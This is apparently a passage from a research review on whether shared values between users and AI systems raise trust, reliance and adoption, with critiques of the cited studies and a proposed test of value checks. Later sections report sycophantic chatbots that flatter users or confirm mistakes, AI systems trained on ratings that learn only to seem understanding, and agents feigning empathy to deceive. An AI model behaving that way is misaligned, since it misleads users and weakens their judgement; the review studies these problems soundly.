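Users' satisfaction fell much more when a chatbot disagreed with them than when it was labeled as belonging to the other party. Once a chatbot disagreed, its party label made little difference.

These figures measure satisfaction, so they are only indirect evidence about trust. Someone may find an argument with a chatbot unpleasant and still consider the chatbot trustworthy.

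People also respond to the political implications of an AI's findings even when the AI expresses no opinion. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three preregistered studies with 804 people in total. Participants read about AI systems that flag unusual patterns in decisions. One system found that a loan manager was unusually likely to reject same-sex couples, and another found that a judge ruled against polluting companies more often than average. Participants trusted the AI's judgement more when its verdict fit their political and moral beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for their general attitude to AI.

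The scenarios presented the AI as a reliable expert system, so differences in its described ability cannot explain the result. Liu and Moore interpret the result as motivated reasoning, in which people accept evidence that suits them and reject evidence that doesn't. A less damning explanation is that people judge a source partly by whether it makes claims they already think are likely. Someone who believes that banks often discriminate against same-sex couples has some reason to find the first verdict credible. She would be judging the AI's accuracy rather than whether it shares her values, although the two are hard to separate when political beliefs include beliefs about facts.

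Messer (2025) found a similar pattern in three experiments with 513 people. In *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?*, participants who thought the bias in an AI's text or images fit their own politics accepted the AI more readily and were more willing to give it access to sensitive functions on their phones. Because this compares people who perceived a match with people who didn't, earlier trust could have shaped whether they perceived one.

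### A null result that may be a mistake

One experiment seems to contradict the others. In *Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation*, Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) had 180 Americans brainstorm solutions to practical problems, once alone and once with a GPT-4 assistant. The assistant took one side, the other or neither on economic policy, automation or workplace hierarchy. Guo and colleagues report that participants judged the assistant no differently when it shared their view.

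However, the four averages and the p-value of 0.094 given for this result are identical to those given for how participants rated their own ideas. One of the averages is for people who had no assistant to judge. This looks like a copying error. Until someone publishes the correct figures, the study is not evidence either way on whether a match changes how people see an assistant.

Its other results suggest that a match affected people's experience somewhat. People found it harder to answer the prompt with an assistant that opposed their view than with a neutral one (3.73 against 4.31 out of 5). Their ideas also shifted toward the assistant's position. On a scale from 0 for one side to 10 for the other, ideas averaged 3.65 when the assistant supported the side at 0, 5.91 when people worked alone, and 7.49 when the assistant supported the side at 10. Yet Guo and colleagues found no correlation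 between how influenced people felt and how far their ideas had shifted. People's impressions of an assistant may therefore reveal little about how it has affected their ideas.

### When a better match means better advice

In some tasks, researchers cannot hold an AI's competence constant while varying how well it matches a person's values, because good advice depends on those values. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues studied a robot that advises a soldier on whether to use an armoured vehicle when searching buildings. The vehicle protects the soldier but takes time to deploy, so whether the robot should recommend it depends on how the soldier weighs health against time.

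The researchers began with a simulation. Going in unprotected loses 10 points of health if there is a threat, and using the vehicle always loses 10 points of time. Suppose a person gives health a weight of 0.65 and time a weight of 0.35, while the robot weights them equally. The expected losses, calculated with each one's own weights, are as follows.

| Chance of a threat | Person: unprotected or in the vehicle | Robot: unprotected or in the vehicle | Result |
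|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.95 or 3.50 | 1.50 or 5.00 | Both prefer to go in unprotected |
| 70% | 4.55 or 3.50 | 3.50 or 5.00 | The person wants the vehicle, but the robot advises against it |

In the simulation, misaligned robots lost trust mainly when risk was high, because the same difference in values that causes a dispute at high risk goes unnoticed at low risk.

The researchers built the assumption that a match causes trust into the simulation, so it cannot show that this is true. Average trust was α/(α + β), where α grew whenever the robot's recommendation turned out at least as well as the alternative by the person's own weights, and β grew whenever it didn't. The simulation does estimate when a mismatch would matter if people behaved this way. Trust was low despite a match when both the person and the robot were extremely cautious, because the robot kept recommending a vehicle that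 usually turned out to be unnecessary.

*Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro, 2025) reports simulations that used language models in place of people. After English conversations about housing, agents with identical values rated their trust in each other at 4.52 on average, compared with 2.06 for agents with opposing values. But the idea that like-minded people trust each other is common in the human writing used to train language models, so these ratings may repeat the idea without adding evidence for it.

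Bhat and colleagues then tested three robots on 24 students, who each completed a 40-site mission with every robot. One robot ignored the student's priorities. Another learned them but still based its advice on its own priorities, and the third learned them and based its advice on the student's.

| | Ignored priorities | Learned but did not use them | Learned and used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
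| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Performance by the student's own priorities | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The difference in trust is large for such a small study, and learning the student's priorities made no difference unless the robot acted on them. Performance did not differ significantly, but it is a poor measure of the quality of the advice because the students made the final decisions and often ignored bad advice. The robot's competence could therefore still explain the difference in trust. The robot that used a student's priorities probably did give better advice by her own standards, and students also felt that they performed better with it.

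The students faced only one level of risk, with threats at 23 of the 40 sites, so only the simulation supports the claim that alignment matters most when risk is high. Testing the claim on people would require using the same robots in a safer mission, where the gap in trust should shrink if the claim is right.

*Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) has the same difficulty. In this study, 18 people used three versions of a planner for the board game Risk, and both trust and perceived alignment differed significantly between the versions. But a planner that ignores a player's strategy both fails at its task and departs from what the player wants, so the study cannot show which of these failures reduced the player's trust.

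*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of a match from the effect of competence. It studies agents that offer help without being asked, and the match is between how far an agent intervenes and how far the user wants it to. When the quality of the work was the same, people chose the agent that respected the user's preference in 88.3% of comparisons. Average trust stayed high while an agent kept to that preference and fell when it repeatedly did not, and a return to good behaviour did not necessarily restore it. Because quality was held constant, competence is a much less likely explanation. However, a preference about how much help to receive is narrower than a value. People can also see at once when an agent oversteps such a preference, but they might take far longer to notice that an assistant undervalues care.

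### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

Most of these experiments do not separate matching a user's decisions from matching her values. An AI adviser can reach the same decision as the user for reasons she rejects, or argue from her values to a decision she would not make. Digital Journal reports that participants in Myers and Everett's study who agreed with an AI adviser's decision still expected to disagree with it in the future. They apparently did not take one shared decision as a sign of shared values.

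Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separately varied what chatbots recommended and the reasons they gave. The 121 participants filled in the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and then read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. For someone who ranks benevolence above achievement, one chatbot recommended the party for the friend's sake, another recommended the party for reasons of achievement, and a third appealed to benevolence but recommended staying home.

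When participants chose which chatbot they would ask for advice, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, and each of the others about 30% of the time. The salient value similarity model would probably have predicted a preference for the chatbot that matched on both counts. Participants may have wanted an adviser who cared about the same things but challenged their first thought, which would be sensible because an adviser who agrees about everything has little to add.

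The preference weakened when participants imagined giving the chatbots new tasks, with choices shifting by 12.9 percentage points towards the chatbot that also shared their decision. This makes sense because the supervisor can ignore an adviser's odd conclusion, but if she lets an assistant answer her students, they receive its conclusion.

Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from questionnaire scores instead of asking what she would do. Someone who ranks benevolence slightly above achievement might still stay home before an important presentation. The chatbot labelled as sharing only her reasons would then have shared her decision too. They also recorded which chatbot people chose, not how much they trusted each one. A person may consult one adviser because it is interesting but trust another more, so the study would have been more informative about trust if participants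 had rated their trust in all three chatbots.

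## Whether a perceived match changes what people rely on and adopt

Much of the evidence that a match raises trust comes from questionnaires or from asking people whose advice they would follow in an imagined situation. Li and Xu, who used imagined scenarios, recommend checking such answers against behaviour. Gao and colleagues recorded behaviour in their writing experiment, but they varied whether participants saw the AI's values, not whether those values matched the participants' own.

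### An investment game with cash at stake

Yokoi and Nakayachi measured trust and reliance in the same people. They had 101 students at a Japanese university choose between two investing strategies, staking 10 points at a time or only 1. Then, in each of ten rounds, the students read about a company starting a new business, saw which stake an AI recommended, and made their own choice. They gained double their stake if the business succeeded and lost it if the business failed.

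For about half the students, chosen at random, the AI recommended their preferred strategy in eight of the ten rounds, and for the rest it did so in two. Its recommendations were right six times out of ten in both groups. The researchers chose that rate after a trial run with an AI that was right seven times out of ten. Students trusted that AI so much that there was little room for a difference between the groups.

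Finally, the students said how many of 15 further investments they would hand over to the AI, knowing that their cash bonus depended on the results. The analysis included 100 of the students. The ratings in the table use a five-point scale.

| | AI shared their strategy (49 students) | AI did not (51 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived value similarity | 3.01 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.27 | 2.85 |
| Perceived ability | 3.10 | 2.74 |
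| Decisions handed over, out of 15 | 8.96 | 8.69 |

Yokoi and Nakayachi report that sharing a strategy had no significant effect on trust or the number of decisions handed over. The trust result depends on a statistical adjustment for how much ability and integrity each student thought the AI had. With that adjustment, the difference between the two groups had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

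But the AI was equally accurate in both groups, so the students who shared its strategy probably rated its ability higher because of the match. If a match raises trust partly by making an AI seem more capable, holding perceived ability constant removes that part of the effect. Without the adjustment, the published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.005 and a difference of 0.58 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The adjusted result shows only whether a match raises trust among people who think the AI equally able and honest.

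Even without adjustment, the students' reliance hardly differed. The gap was 0.27 decisions, or 0.06 standard deviations. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 fewer decisions to 1.9 more, so the match could have had a modest effect that the study did not detect.

A study could easily miss an effect of a perceived match on reliance. Suppose that raising trust by one standard deviation raises reliance by 0.3 standard deviations, and that a match affects reliance only through trust. A difference of 0.58 standard deviations in trust would then produce an expected difference in reliance of 0.58 × 0.3, or about 0.17 standard deviations. A study would need about 1,100 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it.

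### Why the extra trust made so little difference

Yokoi and Nakayachi suggest that the strategy was only a means of earning points. The students and the AI had that goal in both groups, so the AI may have shared the students' most important aim even when its strategy on stakes differed from theirs. This fits the salient value similarity model, in which only values relevant to the situation should affect trust. It may also explain why students who shared the AI's strategy rated its values as only moderately similar to their own.

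But the strategy affected the students' trust, so it probably wasn't completely unimportant to them. A simpler explanation is that they had watched the AI's record for ten rounds and had money at stake in the next 15. A student who expected to be right half the time had good reason to hand over every decision to an AI that was right 60% of the time, whatever she thought of its strategy.

Perceived ability predicted how many decisions students handed over, with a reported p-value below 0.001. That p-value is too low, because the statistical model treated each student's 15 decisions as independent when each student had made a single choice about how many to hand over. The variance between students was about 17.5, almost five times the 3.6 that the model assumes. Allowing for this would raise the p-value to roughly 0.09. The game therefore offers only weak evidence that perceived ability drove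 reliance, though its estimate for ability is much larger than its estimate for a shared strategy.

A match had a clearer effect on behaviour in the armoured-vehicle study by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues. Students more often followed the robot that used their priorities than either of the other two. In that study, good advice depended on the student's priorities, whereas in the investment game the AI's advice was equally profitable whether or not it matched the student's strategy.

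An email assistant is more like the robot than the investment adviser, because whether a refusal is a good reply depends on how the supervisor weighs care against rules. For a task like proofreading, where she and the assistant agree on what counts as an error, a match in values might not affect how much she relies on it.

Yokoi and Nakayachi conclude that if a shared strategy does not affect adoption, developers should have an investment AI recommend whatever earns the most. That is reasonable for a game that rewards only points. But a real investor may refuse to hold shares in a tobacco company or be unable to bear a large loss, so the most profitable advice could be bad for her.

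### Who moves more decisions

In the investment game, students decided how much to delegate before seeing the advice. When people keep the final decision, they can accept some recommendations and reject others, so the effect of a match is harder to summarise. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (2023), Narayanan, Yu and colleagues gave online workers ethical dilemmas about allocating donor kidneys. Some workers saw no AI recommendations, some saw recommendations from an AI with ethical preferences similar to theirs, and some from an AI with different preferences.

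The dissimilar AI had a larger overall effect on people's decisions, but people were more likely to defer to the similar AI when they disagreed with it.

A person can give way more often when a similar AI disagrees with her, yet change more decisions because of a dissimilar one. In an invented example, each AI advises her on 100 cases. The similar AI disagrees with her on 10, and she gives way 40% of the time, so she changes 4 decisions. The dissimilar AI disagrees with her on 40, and she gives way 25% of the time, so she changes 10.

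Either figure alone could mislead a designer. Someone who counted only changed decisions would conclude that people rely more on an AI that doesn't share their values, and someone who looked only at the rate of giving way might overlook how often a mismatched assistant changes what its user does. The rate better measures how readily people defer to a system, and the total better measures how far the system shifts outcomes, such as which patients get kidneys.

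Narayanan and colleagues also report that people gave way to the similar AI because of the values it displayed through its recommendations, not because they perceived it as similar. If that is right, telling users that an assistant shares their values may not change their reliance in the way its advice does.

Another possibility is that people disagree with a similar adviser mainly about close calls. Suppose the supervisor grants extensions when hardship reaches 6 out of 10. An assistant that requires a 7 will disagree with her only about requests that score between 6 and 7, and she may not feel strongly about those. An assistant that requires a 9 will also refuse the student with the family emergency, who scores 8. She might give way to either assistant on a 6 and to neither on an 8. She would then give way to the similar assistant in a larger share of their disagreements, even though she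 is equally willing to defer to either assistant on the same request.

To rule this out, researchers would need to have both AIs oppose the same person on equally difficult cases.

People's judgements about kidney allocation can also change when there is no real match or mismatch. Conitzer, Dickerson and colleagues gave participants random feedback about their own decision-making, presented as coming from an AI. They found some evidence that it influenced whether participants thought a patient should receive a kidney. A value check that describes a user's past decisions to her could therefore affect her next decision, even if the description is wrong.

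### Machines that make human mistakes

The same pattern appeared in a larger study with published rates, although that study was about similar mistakes rather than similar values. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi first had 305 people judge whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. The answers showed which of the 50 cases in each task people usually got wrong.

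The researchers then built decision aids that made the same number of mistakes but on different cases. One kind made mistakes only on the cases people most often got wrong, another only on the cases people most often got right, and a third at random. Another 596 people each worked with one aid. For every case, they gave an answer, saw the aid's advice and gave a final answer. They found out the correct answers for the first 25 cases. For the other 25, they gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

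| Per 100 decisions | Aid wrong where people are wrong | Aid wrong at random | Aid wrong where people are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's first answer differed from the advice | 26 | 44 | 57 |
| Person switched to the advice | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Share of opposing advice taken | 43% | 31% | 26% |

The aid that made human-like mistakes changed fewer decisions than the aid that was wrong where people were right, but people followed its advice much more often when it disagreed with them. They also rated it as more useful and predictable, and estimated its accuracy as about 6 percentage points higher, although both aids were equally accurate. As in the investment game, people seem to have mistaken similarity for ability, in this case even after seeing the correct answers to 25 cases.

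This greater willingness to take opposing advice extended to wrong advice. The researchers estimated that people who disagreed with the human-like aid accepted its advice 47% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. For the less similar aid, which was wrong where people were right, the figures were 36% and 12%. People rejected this aid's bad advice more often, perhaps because it concerned easy cases, such as an obvious adult whom the aid mistook for a teenager.

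The comparison between the aids has a related weakness. Whenever their advice differed, the human-like aid sided with the majority of people. Anyone who disagreed with it in those cases held a minority opinion and may have been less sure of it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues accounted for differences in case difficulty, but that would not remove a difference in confidence between the minority and the majority. Part of the gap between 43% and 26% could therefore come from people's doubt about their own answers rather than greater trust in the aid.

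People's final accuracy was slightly higher with the less similar aid, although the difference was only borderline significant. That aid could correct mistakes that most people made, while a human-like aid is less able to help with the cases people find hardest because it gets them wrong too. The trade-off is different for values, since a supervisor does not want an assistant to correct her concern for students. But she might want it to notice when she has misread a request, and an assistant that thinks exactly as she does would probably misread it too.

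### What adoption surveys mean by "value"

Researchers usually use surveys to study people's decisions to start or keep using AI. Many build on the Technology Acceptance Model, which predicts that people will adopt a technology if they think it is useful and easy to use. The model leaves out some reasons for refusing. *The collaboration code* (2026) points out that people may find an AI tool very useful and still reject it because of privacy or ethical concerns.

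Several newer surveys include "perceived value", but the term usually has nothing to do with shared values. *Factors influencing intention to use AI in business decision making*, a survey of finance professionals in Malaysia, uses it to mean benefits, such as usefulness and enjoyment, minus drawbacks, such as effort and risk. By that definition, an assistant that saves the supervisor five hours a week for a small fee has high perceived value, even if she objects to how it treats her students.

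*Empowered or Constrained?* (2026) reports that perceived value strongly predicted 673 university students' intention to use AI, with a coefficient of 0.385. The paper draws on a theory that defines an activity's value as how worthwhile a person finds it, but a reader looking for evidence on value alignment and adoption could easily mistake this figure for an effect of shared values. Reading the questionnaire items before using such a result can help avoid this mistake.

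### Whether using AI fits a person's values

Heavin, Phillips-Wren and Jefferson (2026), in *An exploratory study of factors influencing the use of Generative AI*, come closer to measuring a match. They surveyed 215 professionals and students, mostly from the United States and Ireland, between October 2023 and July 2024. In three items, they asked whether using ChatGPT or a similar model ran counter to the respondent's values, did not fit their worldview, or was inappropriate given their values. They also asked about trust and usefulness, and used the answers to predict agreement that using such a model to support one's decisions is "a good idea".

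Trust had a coefficient of 0.43, usefulness 0.24, and conflict with one's values −0.19. Trust alone explained 37% of the variation in the answers. Adding usefulness raised this to 45%, and then adding values raised it to 47%. After adjusting for the extra predictor, the researchers estimated that values contributed 1.7 percentage points.

Heavin and colleagues nevertheless call personal values a crucial factor and a "missing link" in explaining the use of AI. The increase is too small to justify those terms, but it may also understate how much values matter. The three sets of answers correlated at between 0.56 and 0.71, and the analysis added values last, so the increase reflects only what trust and usefulness had not already explained. If people distrust ChatGPT because using it conflicts with their values, the analysis counts that effect under trust. The adjustment for perceived ability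 in the investment game creates a similar problem.

The survey also does not distinguish objections to using AI from objections to what it produces, so it is unclear whether a better-aligned system would change these answers. Someone who thinks AI destroys jobs could say that using ChatGPT runs counter to her values, however well its replies fit them, and she would still object if a value check led the assistant to grant the right extensions. Someone else may have no objection to AI in general but find that a particular assistant gives rules too much weight.

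The outcome measure is also limited, because people may not do what they think is a good idea, and one broad question cannot show whether they had important or trivial decisions in mind. About 60% of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 59% used language models only once or twice a week.

Liu (2026) surveyed 637 university students about how intensively they used AI, in *Explaining reported generative AI engagement in higher education*. Perceived usefulness was the strongest predictor of intensity of use. Trust in AI output and the "AI-Alignment Construct", a measure intended to capture ethical compatibility, were also significantly associated with use.

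All of the students already used AI, so the survey left out anyone who had refused to use it on ethical grounds. Those people are the clearest cases of values affecting adoption. Such a survey may show what leads users to use AI more, but it probably underestimates how much values affect the decision to start.

### Benevolence and integrity are different questions

Other surveys ask people whether they think AI has good intentions or sound principles. These beliefs are relevant to trust, but they don't show whether a system's values match the respondent's. For example, a supervisor could rate an assistant high on integrity because it applies a deadline rule honestly and consistently, even if she thinks the rule is too harsh. She could also see it as benevolent towards her even if it refuses to help her student.

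The largest recent example is *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026), which relates beliefs about automated technology to the acceptance of 11 kinds of AI. It uses the 2024–2025 Chinese Social Mentality Survey, which obtained 10,294 valid responses through home interviews in 31 provinces and other regions. People found household robots the most acceptable, at 5.66 out of 7 on average, and virtual companions the least, at 3.96.

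In the main analysis, the coefficients were 0.30 for perceived benefits, 0.056 for integrity and 0.024 for benevolence. Like Heavin and colleagues' figures, these exclude effects that pass through other variables in the model. People who believed AI had integrity also tended to expect more benefits from it, and including this indirect effect brings the total for integrity to about 0.10. The indirect effects for benevolence nearly cancelled out, so its total stayed at about 0.02.

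These small numbers may partly reflect poor measurement. The questionnaire used only one item each for integrity and benevolence, compared with six for benefits, and less reliable measures usually have weaker associations with other variables. The analysis also left out 3,677 people, more than a third of the total, mostly because they answered "do not know" to important questions. Their choices may depend more on general impressions of AI's intentions, since they know less about what it can do.

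The table shows the main results. The coefficients are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different questions and outcomes.

| Survey | Measure related to values | Its association with the outcome | Association for usefulness or benefits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavin and colleagues | Using AI conflicts with one's values | −0.19 | 0.24 | Thinks it a good idea to use AI for decisions |
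| Liu | Ethical compatibility | Significant, but weaker than usefulness | Strongest predictor | Reported intensity of use |
| Ding and colleagues | AI has integrity | 0.056 | 0.30 | Finds 11 kinds of AI acceptable |
| Ding and colleagues | AI is benevolent | 0.024 | 0.30 | Finds 11 kinds of AI acceptable |

Usefulness or benefits had the larger coefficient in every row. But treating usefulness and trust as competing influences may be misleading. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies and found that usefulness influenced acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes. In their model, people trust AI more when they find it useful, and are then more willing to use it. Surveys taken at one time cannot confirm that order, since people who trust a system may also be more likely to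 believe it is useful.

Many adoption models leave out shared values. For example, Zhao, You and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Consumers Trust and Accept AI Agents?*, surveyed 632 people in China and explained trust in AI agents by the pleasure and benefits people expected from them, how human the agents seemed, and how much people knew about them. The data supported all of the proposed links, including the one from trust to acceptance. Because the survey didn't measure shared values, it couldn't detect their influence.

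Surveys also tend to measure only what people plan to do. Hester (2026), in *Behavioral Intention and Actual Use of ChatGPT in Higher Education*, notes that research on students focuses on whether they intend to adopt AI tools. Hester used existing survey data on how often 751 people in higher education said they used ChatGPT, which is a closer measure of behaviour but still relies on their memory.

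A direct test would randomly offer people one of two assistants of equal quality and price, only one of which fit their values. After a month or two, the researchers could count how many people were still using their assistant and how many of its emails they had edited. The study should also include people who have avoided AI, because regular users have already decided that any objections they have are not serious enough to stop them.

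### Using systems without trusting them

Some people use a system even though they have doubts about it. In the investment game, students whose AI did not share their strategy gave it an average trust rating of 2.85 out of 5, slightly below the middle of the scale. They still handed it 58% of their remaining decisions, with their own money at stake. These are group averages, so they do not show how many students both distrusted the AI and relied on it.

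People may also put perceived capability ahead of moral trust, even for ethical decisions. *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people made ethical decisions with a human or AI expert that either advised them or made the decision. Participants considered the human experts more morally trustworthy but less capable than the AI, and they accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often.

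The Chinese survey found something similar for worries about AI. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to accept it (coefficient 0.055), even after the analysis controlled for perceived benefits, trust and knowledge of AI. Ding and colleagues suggest that people can be open to a technology and still alert to its dangers, and that confidence in government regulation might make them more comfortable accepting risks they know about. The association did not hold for the least familiar products, so people who pay attention to AI may simply hear more about both its uses and its problems.

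Continued use is therefore poor evidence that users perceive a match. The supervisor might keep her assistant because it drafts routine replies quickly, but still read every message about an extension because she doubts its judgement. Her subscription would count as adoption, but she would rely on the assistant little for the decisions where its values matter most. A company would learn more about whether its assistant fits her values from which drafts she rewrites than from how often she opens the program.

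## Finding out whether a value check creates undeserved trust

Suppose the thesis supervisor adds a value check to her email assistant and then rewrites fewer of its drafts. The assistant may be serving her better, or the check may have made her less careful. Her trust would rise either way, so researchers need to test whether the check helps her catch drafts she would not want to send.

### How a check can reassure people wrongly

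A check that is usually right can still do harm. If it has marked fifty drafts "fits your values" and the supervisor agreed each time, she has good reason to read the next one less closely. If that draft refuses the student with the family emergency and the check wrongly marks it as a fit, she may be more likely to approve it than if she had no check.

Hegemann and colleagues also suggest training AI systems on their scale, either by having a grading model fill it in on the user's behalf or by predicting what users would answer, but they warn that such a system may learn only to appear understanding. If writing "I know how much your students matter to you" raises an assistant's score as much as granting the right extensions does, training rewards both equally. Hegemann and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the score with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression.

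Simpler ratings have already caused this kind of trouble. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An assistant could also manage its user's impression of it during a conversation. Centeio Jorge and colleagues note that an agent which thinks its user trusts it too little could become more trustworthy or only seem more trustworthy, for instance by starting to justify its instructions. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which an agent pretends to understand people in order to deceive or misdirect them.

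### What flattering chatbots do to trust and judgement

Users add to the problem when they treat agreement as a sign of quality. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, as published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

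After that conversation, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Their trust in its morals rose by 0.45 points and their trust in its performance by 0.43, on scales from 0 to 7. The chatbot's agreement seems to have improved people's opinion of it in general, as well as making it seem more like-minded.

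Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Flattery had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. This is a concern for value checks, because a chart or a score looks impartial.

The other chatbot in the live experiment, however, was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Some of the difference in trust may therefore be users' reaction to being condemned.

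Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to put accuracy first, flatter mildly or flatter strongly. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly flattering one 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version. The accuracy-first version scored lower than the ordinary one on trust (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5), respectfulness and satisfaction. Extra flattery did not significantly raise any of these ratings.

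Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so these participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may also have had a colder tone, and the experiment did not separate the effect of tone from the effect of its readiness to disagree. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever version gave the feedback, so the ratings were a poor guide to how useful the help had been.

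Bo and colleagues' experiment shows more directly that users can miss the harm. They had 24 students fix two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. One chatbot confirmed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. Students relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the first chatbot and 3% with the second. They also got worse results with the first, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference in how readily the chatbots agreed. The researchers designed the first chatbot to confirm mistakes, so the 47.4% rate does not apply to ordinary chatbots.

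The largest experiment had more hopeful results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot that gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Chatbot users who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than participants who had no chatbot. They should have ended up further apart if flattery pushes people further towards what they already want. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite of what happened.

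A more flattering version of the chatbot weakened this effect, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though this difference was only borderline significant. Along with Naveed and Fain's results, this suggests that people like roughly the amount of agreement chatbots already offer, and that developers would gain little by adding more.

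Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn from a chatbot's arguments and discount the flattery they expect. If so, a new value check could be riskier than a familiar chatbot, because users have not yet learned how much to discount its approval. The experiments also differ in what they measured. Investment advice can contain useful facts even when it flatters, but someone who asks whether she treated a friend badly may get little besides approval from a flattering reply.

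Warning users about flattery may not be enough to prevent undeserved trust. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes simulated users who knew that a chatbot might flatter them but not how much. They quickly became sceptical of a chatbot that flattered constantly, but one that flattered less obviously could still lead them into false beliefs. Real people may reason differently from these idealised users, though probably not more carefully.

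### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Explanations can persuade people to accept errors, so a check that explains its verdict isn't necessarily safer than one that only gives a score. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as the AI.

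| The AI's response contained | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only an answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased it for right answers and reduced it for wrong ones. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

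In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried giving people arguments on both sides. Each participant judged eight AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems without being able to check the solutions. Four of the answers were wrong. The shares of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the reported accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
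|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 47% |
| An argument for it | 75% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that measure, people who saw no explanation did worst, although the paper concludes that one-sided explanations create false trust. One-sided explanations led people to accept a few more wrong answers and many more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of what they accepted. Anyone testing a value check should therefore report how many bad outputs people accepted, as well as the share of accepted outputs that were bad.

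The two-sided explanations did best on both measures, but each group had only 25 people. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 14 percentage points, which is more than the 11-point gap between the one-sided and two-sided explanations. The approach is promising but needs a larger trial.

For the supervisor, a one-sided explanation might read "This reply applies your deadline rule consistently." A two-sided one would add "You ranked care above rules, and this student reports a family emergency." The check could also cite her written statement as a source by quoting its line about emergencies. It should display the quotation rather than a link, since 189 of the 308 people in the factual study never opened a source.

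### Planting known conflicts

Researchers can test whether a check helps by giving people outputs known to conflict with their values and counting how many they catch. Bo et al. and Palod et al. similarly planted errors, but a programming error is wrong for everyone, whereas a conflict with values depends on the person.

1. Before users see the assistant or the check, ask how they would handle about 100 realistic requests.
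2. Several weeks later, show each user one output per request. Choose them so that about 20 go against what she decided.
3. Assign half the users at random to see the check with each output.
4. Ask everyone to accept or reject every output, and then to rate their trust in the assistant.
5. Compare the two groups on conflicts caught, good outputs wrongly rejected, and trust.

Researchers can separate a conflict of values from poor writing by including users with different values. A polite refusal of an extension could conflict with the supervisor's values but be a good output for a colleague who never makes exceptions. If each draft conflicts with some people's values and is a good output for others, differences in writing quality largely cancel out.

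The researchers should also report separately how many of the conflicts the check fails to flag are caught by users, since this shows whether people have stopped reading for themselves. A check that flags 15 of 20 conflicts might raise the total caught and still make users miss the other five.

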